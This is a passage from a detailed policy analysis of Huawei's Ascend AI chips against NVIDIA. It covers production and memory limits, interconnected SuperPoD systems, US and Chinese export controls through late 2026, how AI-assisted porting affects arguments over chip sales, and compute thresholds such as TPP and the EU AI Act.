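| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The general picture is more certain. Half of Huawei's chips use memory too slow to be good at generating text, and about a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the supply of which may not last. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

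Huawei also lacks advanced chipmaking tools. Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's. SMIC can partly compensate for its older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower, costs more and produces more faults.

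Larger chips would make up for the lower density, but they are harder to make because each is more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin a chip. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre processors work. With the same number of defects per square millimetre, only about 35% would work at 400 square millimetres, and 18% at 665. That is probably why Huawei went from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950.

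Software could ease the memory shortage a little. Operators can get more from the same supply of HBM by using models that need less memory, or serving software that sends prompt processing to 950PRs and keeps the 950DTs for generating answers. But NVIDIA's customers can use most of the same methods.

### What doubling Ascend's utilisation would achieve

Suppose coding agents doubled the utilisation of every Ascend chip that Huawei makes in 2026. The effect on the gap with NVIDIA depends on a few assumptions:

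- Huawei's output is worth 880,000 H100s at peak speed and NVIDIA's is worth 23 million, as Epoch AI estimates.
- Ascend chips start at a utilisation of 20% and NVIDIA's at 40%. These are round numbers for illustration.
- NVIDIA's utilisation stays the same.
- Arithmetic, rather than memory or communication, limits the work.

Multiplying output by utilisation gives these results, in H100s running at full speed:

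| Ascend utilisation | Huawei | NVIDIA | Huawei as a share of NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 176,000 | 9.2 million | 1.9% |
| 40% | 352,000 | 9.2 million | 3.8% |
| 100% | 880,000 | 9.2 million | 9.6% |

Doubling utilisation adds 176,000 to Huawei's total, which closes about 2% of the gap with NVIDIA. Even perfect software would leave Huawei with less than a tenth of NVIDIA's total.

A starting point of 20% may also overstate the gains available from better software. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. An appendix names the H200 instead, but the two have the same arithmetic speed. The 910C has about 80% of that speed on paper, so its utilisation must have been about three quarters of NVIDIA's. On those numbers, fully matching NVIDIA's software would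 raise Ascend's throughput by only a third. The gap is probably wider for large training runs. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model, R2, on Ascend and could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help.

The doubling would still help as much as another 1.5 million Ascends, which Huawei could not build because it could not get the memory. It would also improve chips that customers already own. DeepSeek could need 100,000 Ascend 950s to train a model of the largest size, rather than Liang's 200,000. A single laboratory could gain a great deal from better software even while the national totals stayed far apart.

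Better software would only briefly keep Huawei from losing ground to NVIDIA. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, roughly doubling every year. Huawei would have to roughly double its chip utilisation each year to offset that growth, and it would have no room left to improve after two or three years.

### Are these estimates too pessimistic?

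In December 2025, McGuire argued against the Trump administration's announced decision to allow sales of the H200 to China. An advocate of strict controls has a reason to stress how far behind Huawei is, since that makes NVIDIA's chips look more valuable to China. But McGuire's more aggressive scenario is generous to Huawei, assuming 2 million chips in 2026, half a million more than Epoch AI now expects, and 4 million in 2027. In that scenario, Huawei's computing power is still only 4% of NVIDIA's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

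The figure for 2027 may be too low, because it assumes that Huawei makes only 950s that year. If all 4 million chips were 960s, which are twice as fast, the share would be about 4%. Making that many 960s would take a huge supply of HBM, so the true share should be below 4%.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) is more optimistic about die production. It estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. That would seriously challenge NVIDIA in volume, even though each Ascend 950 needs two dies. But the chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of HBM.

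Morgan Stanley was more positive about speed. Its May 2026 figures, reported in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*, show the Ascend 950 producing 50% to 150% more tokens a second than NVIDIA's H20. This is useful evidence that the 950 works well in practice, but the H20 is a weak chip. By McGuire's figures, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, so the 950 should have about three times as much as the H20. A lead of 50% to 150% is no more than the specifications suggest, at least for work that depends on arithmetic.

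China also has chip makers other than Huawei. Morgan Stanley expects Huawei to have 62% of the domestic market in 2026, with Cambricon second at 14%. If computing power is proportional to market share, all Chinese makers together would produce about 6% as much of it as NVIDIA. But a comparison of the two countries should also count AMD and Google, and McGuire estimates that Google's own chips added computing power equal to about a third of NVIDIA's total in 2025.

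The best argument for optimism is that memory speed matters more than arithmetic for much of today's inference. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone will reach 3.2% of NVIDIA's in 2028 when measured by memory speed, compared with about 1% by arithmetic. Better software can also raise inference output by far more than the doubling above. On the same NVIDIA rack and at the same speed per user, one serving program produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and another produced 9,228. If Ascend's software improved from the level of the worse program to that of the better one, each chip's output would rise nearly fivefold, which would still not make up for a 25-fold difference in production.

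Chinese memory production should grow a lot after 2028. In Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is far more than Huawei makes now and might be enough for several very large training runs, but it is only 12% to 18% of what NVIDIA is likely to make in 2028.

### Connecting more of the weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting many of them. Xu told customers that China would lag in chipmaking for a relatively long time and that Huawei would rely on large systems, which it calls SuperPoDs. CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers and that its largest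 clusters can support up to a million processors.

In the formula, this raises the number of chips to make up for the low speed of each one. Xu said an Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of NVIDIA's 72-chip Rubin rack. A customer could therefore match the Huawei system on paper with seven NVIDIA racks, or about 500 chips. The Atlas 950 takes up 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres.

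The quality of the connections is a real strength. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text for one user if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, so each layer has to move

32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 ≈ 6 million bytes

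At 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of the network between DeepSeek's H800 servers, this takes 121 microseconds. With two batches taking turns, the model's 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds per token, so a user can get at most 67 tokens a second. No kernel could raise that limit without changing the model or what it sends. The same calculation for faster connections gives:

| System | Gigabytes a second per chip | Highest possible tokens a second per user |
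|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's H800 network | 50 | 67 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 400 | about 540 |
| NVIDIA's GB200 rack | 900 | about 1,200 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 1,000 | about 1,350 |

Real systems are much slower than this, because computation takes time too. CloudMatrix also has enough chips to give each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts its own, an advantage that these numbers leave out. An NVIDIA rack has only 72 chips.

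The figure for the Atlas 950 is the least reliable. In NVIDIA's rack and in CloudMatrix, all the chips can send data at full speed at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this for the Atlas 950's 8,192 chips. Huawei groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a pod and eight pods into the full system, and distant chips have to share the connections between them. Each chip can send 1,000 gigabytes a second into the network, but far less may arrive when all the chips are sending at once. Software can help by keeping most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, so a large cluster needs better software than a small one to reach the same utilisation.

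Huawei's forecast suggests that some of the extra capacity goes to waste. Xu said the Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the earlier 384-chip system. It has 21 times as many chips, so each chip would do about 80% as much work as before. Some of that drop may come from the 950's smaller processor rather than the network.

Large systems also break down more often. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average. A job on 8,192 chips would then lose one about every five hours, while a job on 500 chips would lose one about every four days. After each failure, a training run usually has to go back to its last saved state. Huawei says its optical connections can switch to another path so quickly that a connection fault never affects the software, but that does not help when a chip fails.

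These drawbacks may be acceptable to a developer with one important model to train. A big cluster can finish a job that a small one never could, and China can build the power stations and buildings it needs. But connecting chips does not increase the supply of them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei will make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full Atlas 950 systems if it used them for nothing else. On paper, all 39 together would equal about 260 of NVIDIA's Rubin racks.

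## What cheaper porting does to the arguments over selling chips to China

Much of the debate over selling American chips to China is about software. Supporters of strict controls count China's weak software as part of the damage the controls do. Supporters of sales hope CUDA will keep Chinese developers dependent on an American company. Cheap porting weakens both arguments, so each side has to rely more on its others. Huawei's shortage of chips would still limit China even if porting cost nothing.

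### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US began requiring a licence to send China any AI chip as capable as NVIDIA's A100, a 2020 model. According to McGuire, the aim was to stop China from gathering enough chips to develop or run AI models at scale. NVIDIA responded with chips designed to stay just within the limits, such as the H800. The US tightened the limits to cover those chips in October 2023, and NVIDIA then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic. In December 2024 the US restricted high-bandwidth memory too. The same update added 140 more companies and organisations to a trade blacklist, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

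The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200. McGuire writes that the decision came partly from a worry that Huawei was becoming a real competitor, which would make the controls less effective.

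From January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to export H200s individually. NVIDIA had to bring the chips from Taiwan through the US, where the government collected a 25% tariff. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

A second CSIS paper, *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, points out that governments did not traditionally use export controls as leverage in negotiations. The H200 decision followed trade talks, so Chinese buyers could reasonably fear that the next round would reverse it.

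The newest US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with renting. Chinese developers had been able to use NVIDIA's best chips in data centres outside China, mostly in South-East Asia. BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, said in announcing the rule that it would stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes:

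- A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.
- Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, except when the customer is a US company.
- Chinese chip designers have fewer ways to use foreign factories.
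- The US formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced.

### Beijing's own limits

For most of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. In July a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). That month, Chinese officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to put Chinese chips first for inference.

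Beijing could let in fewer than 200,000 chips in total. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten approved buyers had the full allowance, Washington would let them buy at least five times as many chips as Beijing would let in.

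By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Measured by peak speed, the chips in Hong Kong would equal about two thirds of everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

But the figure of 600,000 chips came from two unnamed people, and it is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October. If those sales had covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. Either NVIDIA had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the stockpile was smaller than reported.

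On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

At the start of December 2026, the position was roughly this:

| Chip | US position | Beijing's position |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Allowed again since July 2025 | Has refused imports |
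| H200 | Licensed for ten companies, but NVIDIA has stopped shipping | Small numbers, for training |
| RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful workstation card | Complies with the export rules | Has signalled that some companies may buy it |
| Blackwell and later data-centre chips | Barred | No legal imports to limit |
| NVIDIA chips rented abroad | Licence needed for large amounts of computing power | No limit reported |

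The workstation card could matter more than you would expect from its modest speed. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Beijing considered allowing the card into China because AI companies were struggling to find enough computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of the cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

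### Chinese chips lack software

Bruegel argues most clearly that software makes the controls more effective. It says NVIDIA's lasting advantage depends on CUDA as well as on its chips, and it expects the US advantage to narrow if Chinese companies can do without CUDA, even if only inside China. In June 2026 it thought the outcome was uncertain because Chinese developers still reported serious problems with CANN. DeepSeek has since begun serving customers on Ascend 950s, so the software penalty for inference is now clearly smaller, at least for a company as capable as DeepSeek.

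The hardware gap is much larger than the software gap. In the previous section's example, Huawei had less than a tenth of NVIDIA's useful computing power even with perfect software.

Cheaper porting therefore barely weakens McGuire's case for keeping the controls. McGuire calculates that three million H200s sold in one year would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce annually until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each would get 750,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the largest data centre had when McGuire was writing. This argument doesn't depend on CUDA, because an extra H200 adds the same computing power to a country short of chips however good Ascend's software is.

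Events since the US restricted chip rentals support McGuire's view. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the startup Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next major model. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Both companies could use coding agents to port their software, but they would still be short of chips. The rule was only weeks old, though, so it is too early to say how well the companies will adapt.

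Dependence on CUDA was never likely to stop a country from switching to other chips when it had no other choice. A company that cannot buy NVIDIA chips will port its software at almost any expense, because otherwise it has nothing to run its models on. CUDA can delay such a company but can't do much more.

The delay has still been valuable to the US. Liang Wenfeng expected at most three years of use from a Huawei chip. If a port takes 12 months, the chip does useful work for 24 of its 36 months. Cutting the port to one month raises that to 35 months, or 46% more. In practice, companies port one model at a time and run whatever already works, so they would gain less. But they would gain something with every new generation of chips, because each one needs new kernels.

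Critics of the controls can reply that national totals are the wrong measure. China may need only one or two laboratories at the frontier, and Beijing could direct chips to them. Huawei's expected output of 950DTs in 2026 is larger than the 200,000 Ascend 950s that Liang thought the largest models require. If the software works, one laboratory could get enough chips even if the rest of the country had too few.

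That would work only for a while. McGuire notes that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer that needs 200,000 chips this year would need 840,000 next year, unless the chips improve or developers find more efficient methods.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Jensen Huang, who led NVIDIA until November 2026, argued for years that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) mentions this argument, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has also argued against leaving that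 market to Huawei.

The argument for selling chips to China is that Chinese developers who use CUDA will find it hard to leave, and that NVIDIA's sales take both revenue and users from Huawei. Those users would otherwise find Huawei's bugs and write software for its chips.

Cheaper porting weakens the first claim most. Dependence is useful to the US only if a cut-off would hurt China. Chips that China has already bought would keep working, so the harm would come from having to move later work to other chips. If that move takes a year, the threat of a cut-off is serious, but if it takes a month, the threat loses more than 90% of its force, at least as far as software is concerned.

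Some workloads still take more than a month to move to Ascend, since even DeepSeek still seems to train on NVIDIA's chips. The tie to NVIDIA is therefore probably already weak for inference but still fairly strong for training. Beijing's policy is consistent with this, as it has allowed some H200s for training while steering inference to Chinese chips.

Chinese companies may also want NVIDIA's chips because they are better. After four years of controls, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. A company that needs four Huawei chips to replace one of NVIDIA's would have a good reason to keep buying from NVIDIA even if porting were free. Huang could fairly say that sales would keep Chinese developers on American chips as long as the sales continued. But if the supply stopped, customers who had stayed for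 the quality could switch to other chips and keep working, though with lower performance.

The claim about Huawei's revenue depends on Huawei having chips that it would fail to sell if NVIDIA were competing, not on software. In August 2026, one of its main models was sold out, according to Amanda Liang (2026) in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. As long as that remains the case, a modest number of H200s would add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei.

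More competition could still force Huawei to lower its prices. If, for illustration, it had to cut the average price of its 1.5 million chips by $3,000, it would lose $4.5 billion a year that it could have spent on research and factories. But NVIDIA could cause a fall like that only by selling China enough chips to ease its shortage, and the purpose of the controls is to create that shortage. Anyone who favours sales on these grounds must believe that weakening Huawei over several years matters more than limiting Chinese AI now. That view is defensible for someone who thinks China will eventually make plenty of chips anyway.

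Coding agents weaken the argument that selling NVIDIA chips to China holds Huawei back by keeping developers on CUDA. A new platform used to need thousands of developers to write its kernels and report its faults. Agents can now do some of this work, so Huawei loses less when developers work on CUDA instead. Huawei still benefits from large customers who run its chips at full load, because some faults appear only then.

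Sales to China also give NVIDIA money it can spend on better chips. Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of NVIDIA's revenue. Technopolis News reports a forecast from the bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost the company between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Kress expected no harm to overall revenue, because other customers were waiting for its newer chips. If that is right, the loss of research money is small for now, but it would become significant if demand elsewhere fell.

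### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Many critics say the US export controls backfired by giving Huawei a protected market and pushing Chinese developers off CUDA. Bruegel partly agrees, but it attributes Huawei's captive market to Beijing's subsidies, cheap energy and purchasing preferences as well as to the controls.

The H200 offers a partial test of which mattered more. If US controls were the main reason Chinese companies bought from Huawei, lifting them should have sent those companies back to NVIDIA. The US lifted them for the H200, a powerful chip that Chinese companies wanted, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Technopolis News cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on NVIDIA's better hardware.

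In December 2025, McGuire gave a different explanation for Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20, calling it almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That looks less convincing now, because Beijing also limited the H200, which has six times the H20's processing power. Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but leaving 600,000 H200s in storage during a severe shortage would be a large sacrifice for a bargaining tactic.

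When the US tightened its rules in November, Chinese companies quickly changed their plans. AsiaOne reports that Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on NVIDIA chips in 2027, but was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting NVIDIA hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. Beijing had already been urging companies to buy Chinese for years, so the timing strongly suggests that the US rule caused the shift.

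Both governments have therefore helped Huawei, and the effects of their policies are hard to separate completely. China adopted self-sufficiency in chips as a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the controls. But the controls gave it a much stronger reason to hurry and gave Chinese companies a reason to cooperate. Without the controls, Beijing would probably have found it harder to persuade Tencent to accept slower chips.

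The controls did little to push developers off CUDA before November 2026, at least for training. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow in China. An export lawyer told the site that this training may have taken place in data centres abroad. Developers had no need to port their training code as long as they could rent NVIDIA's chips, but the new rule gives them a reason to do so.

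If porting takes little work, losing Chinese developers to Huawei's CANN matters less to the US than it used to. Developers who can leave CUDA in a few weeks can return just as quickly, which weakens the old fear that a generation of Chinese engineers would learn CANN and never come back. If the US decided in 2028 to allow sales to China again, NVIDIA could win back many of the customers it had lost, provided that its chips were still better and Beijing allowed the imports.

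Critics of the controls reasonably respond that software Chinese companies write under pressure stays available after the pressure ends. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code, and DeepSeek has since published kernels and a complete serving program for Ascend. Future AI models will learn from that code and write better Ascend kernels. The controls have thus helped fix the shortage of examples that used to make models so bad at programming Huawei's chips.

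Easier porting could help Huawei's Chinese rivals even more. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chip maker it has invested in, while Alibaba and ByteDance plan to invest more in their own chips. Each of these chips needs its own software. In the past, dividing Chinese developers among so many platforms would have left every platform with poor kernels. If a model can write kernels for five chips almost as easily as for one, China can support several chip makers at once.

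Chinese chip designers will still need factories. AsiaOne's sources say Chinese production cannot keep up with demand, and three of them expect Chinese cloud companies' total investment in AI to slow. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers because of the new rule, so those designers may now compete with Huawei for room in SMIC's factories. Some of the money that the controls keep from NVIDIA will therefore not reach any Chinese chip maker, because companies will spend less.

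### Could Huawei sell abroad?

Some people worry that Huawei will do with AI chips what it did with telecoms equipment, and become a cheap supplier to much of the world. Software matters more for those foreign sales than for sales within China. Customers in Malaysia or Egypt can usually buy American chips, and don't have a team of Huawei engineers on site. They will choose Huawei's Ascend chips only if their models run on them without much trouble, so cheap porting removes one of the main objections to buying them.

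Huawei has begun to look for these customers:

- **Malaysia.** The government was seriously considering the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth $494 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. It had signed nothing by September. It would be the first foreign government to choose Chinese accelerators openly over American ones.
- **Egypt.** Huawei offered to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centres. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) says that the US State Department was putting together a rival bid with NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft.
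- **Latin America.** Huawei's cloud business was considering whether to install Ascend chips there, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

These deals are small. The Egyptian bid is for about 0.1% of the chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. If Malaysia spent its entire budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, or less than 2% of Huawei's output. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large cluster of AI chips outside China.

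Huawei has few chips to spare for larger exports. The 910C was sold out in China in August, and the newer 950 was still in limited production in September. Large exports would leave fewer chips for Chinese laboratories, which is one aim of the US controls. Beijing would also find it awkward to defend such exports to companies such as Tencent that cannot get enough chips.

Beijing might accept that trade-off for diplomatic reasons. A few thousand chips are enough for a small country's national project, and a government that builds its public services on Huawei's systems may go on buying from Huawei for years. Huawei's production outlook was improving and it wanted customers from South-East Asia to the Middle East, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story about Malaysia. But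 cheap porting makes this dependence less of a danger in the long run, since those governments could also leave Huawei more easily.

The US has tried to block these exports directly by warning in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could break its export rules. No government has yet openly defied the warning. Malaysia might be the first, and how the US responded would show whether it is willing to punish a friendly country.

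US policy could also give Huawei some of its best opportunities. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and The National reported a week later that NVIDIA had halted shipments to South-East Asia. Customers there waiting for licences have more reason to consider Huawei. Cheap porting makes that option more realistic, so the US has more to lose by restricting countries that are not its main concern. Supporters of the rule can answer that Chinese companies were behind much of the demand in the region, and that customers with no Chinese links should be able to get licences.

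Concern about Huawei's exports is a poor reason for selling H200s to China. If Chinese companies had plenty of NVIDIA chips at home, Huawei would have more Ascends to sell abroad. McGuire adds that Chinese cloud companies, which have lacked the chips to build data centres around the world, could then do so and compete with American providers.

Easier porting mostly helps countries that make neither kind of chip, because it lets them bargain with more suppliers. Bruegel says that Europe has no major AI chip designer and nothing comparable to CUDA or CANN. It suggests targeted industrial policy and a focus on open-source software in fields where Europe is already strong, such as AI for cars and climate modelling. Software that runs on several makers' chips would suit that plan.

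### What would refute each argument

Several of these arguments have one version that depends on software and another that does not. The table separates them because cheap porting can defeat the first without defeating the second.

| Argument | What it assumes about software | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls work better because Chinese chips lack software | Porting to Ascend is slow, or leaves the chips running slowly | A laboratory without special help from Huawei trains a large model on Ascends within weeks of getting them, at a utilisation close to NVIDIA's |
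| Controls work because China lacks chips | Nothing | Chinese laboratories match the best American models for several years using only Chinese chips |
| Sales keep Chinese developers dependent on the US | Leaving CUDA is slow and expensive | A company with plenty of NVIDIA chips moves its training to Ascends in a month or two without losing quality |
| Sales deny Huawei revenue | Nothing | NVIDIA sells China large numbers of chips, and Huawei still sells out at the same prices |
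| Controls created Huawei's market | Nothing | The US allows sales for several years, and Beijing still keeps most of the chips out |
| Controls drive developers off CUDA for good | Developers who have left do not return | NVIDIA's chips become available again, and most developers go back within months |
| Huawei will become a major exporter once its software works | Foreign customers can run their models without Huawei's engineers | The software works well abroad, but Huawei still exports only a few thousand chips a year |

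## What it does to rules that measure or track computing power

Governments can oversee AI hardware without banning its sale, and easier porting of software between chips affects each method differently. A rule based on a chip's peak speed doesn't depend on software, so easier porting doesn't change which chips it covers. A scheme that needs the chip maker's help works less well once buyers can easily switch to a maker that won't help.

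| Rule or proposal | What it depends on | Effect of better or more portable kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Chip threshold | Peak speed of one chip | The number stays the same, but the chip does more useful work |
| Data-centre threshold | Combined peak speed of many chips | The same |
| Training threshold | Total arithmetic used to train a model | Developers reach it sooner |
| Location checks and reporting | Cooperation from chip makers and owners | Little, unless buyers move to makers outside the scheme |
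| Limits on access to AI models | Who can use the models that write kernels | They could slow porting itself |

### Chip thresholds

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced TPP to replace a measure that had left the word "operation" undefined. The calculation is

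TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second (in trillions) × bits in each input

added up over all the chip's processing units. Specification sheets also count a multiply-add as two operations, so in practice you can multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits. NVIDIA's H200 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number has half the bits, so the TPP is the same. When the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

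Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance per square millimetre of silicon. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) added the limits behind the H200 decision. US officials will consider individual applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, but the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not.

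The TPP formula doesn't include kernels. NVIDIA's H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370. If better kernels raise its utilisation from 25% to 50%, its TPP stays the same, but it does as much work as a chip running at 25% with a TPP of 4,740, which is almost at the main threshold.

Regulators could limit measured speed instead, but then a faster kernel could push a chip over the limit after thousands of customers had bought it. Peak speed is a cruder measure but more stable. No kernel can exceed it, so a cautious regulator can set the threshold assuming that the software will eventually be excellent.

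Better kernels could help with enforcement. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent US laboratory has to confirm the specifications of a sample from each shipment to China. A speed test shows only that a chip can run at least as fast as it did in the test. If the laboratory uses a poor kernel, it could fail to notice that a chip's maker has understated its peak speed.

### The limit on rented chips

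The November 2026 rule on renting applies a similar measure to whole data centres. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for Chinese customers as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

The limit still allows substantial training runs. The main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which are about as fast as H200s at the arithmetic involved. On 760 chips, it would take about five months. Better kernels that raised utilisation by half would cut that to a little over three months without changing the data centre's TPP. But V3 is a 2024 model, and today's largest training runs would take years on a cluster of this size.

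The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know both who its customers are and what they are running.

### Training thresholds

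Some laws set thresholds by how much arithmetic goes into a model instead of by the speed of the chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

An operation counts the same on any chip. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 billion operations for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total, just over a third of the EU threshold. Training the same model in the same way on Ascend chips would have taken the same number of operations.

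Utilisation does affect how quickly a developer gets there. These are the times for 10,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic:

| Utilisation | Days to reach 10²⁵ | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59 | 585 |
| 40% | 29 | 293 |

Better kernels therefore bring more developers within reach of the thresholds without changing the law. That seems to be how such laws should work, since the extra arithmetic goes into more capable models. Lower precision has a similar effect, because a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do twice as many operations a second. These laws count each operation in full, whereas TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

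Enforcement becomes a little harder. Developers can calculate their own totals from the size of the model and the amount of training data, but an outsider may know only how many chips ran and for how long. If 10,000 H100s ran for 45 days, they performed 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations at 20% utilisation or 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 40%, and the EU threshold lies between the two. Outsiders can estimate utilisation in training fairly well for NVIDIA's chips, but much less well for an Ascend running new AI-written kernels.

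Models that need less arithmetic are a bigger problem for these laws than portable kernels are. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that smaller models are becoming more valuable as people adopt them for specific uses. A model can be very capable and still take fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train.

### Finding the chips

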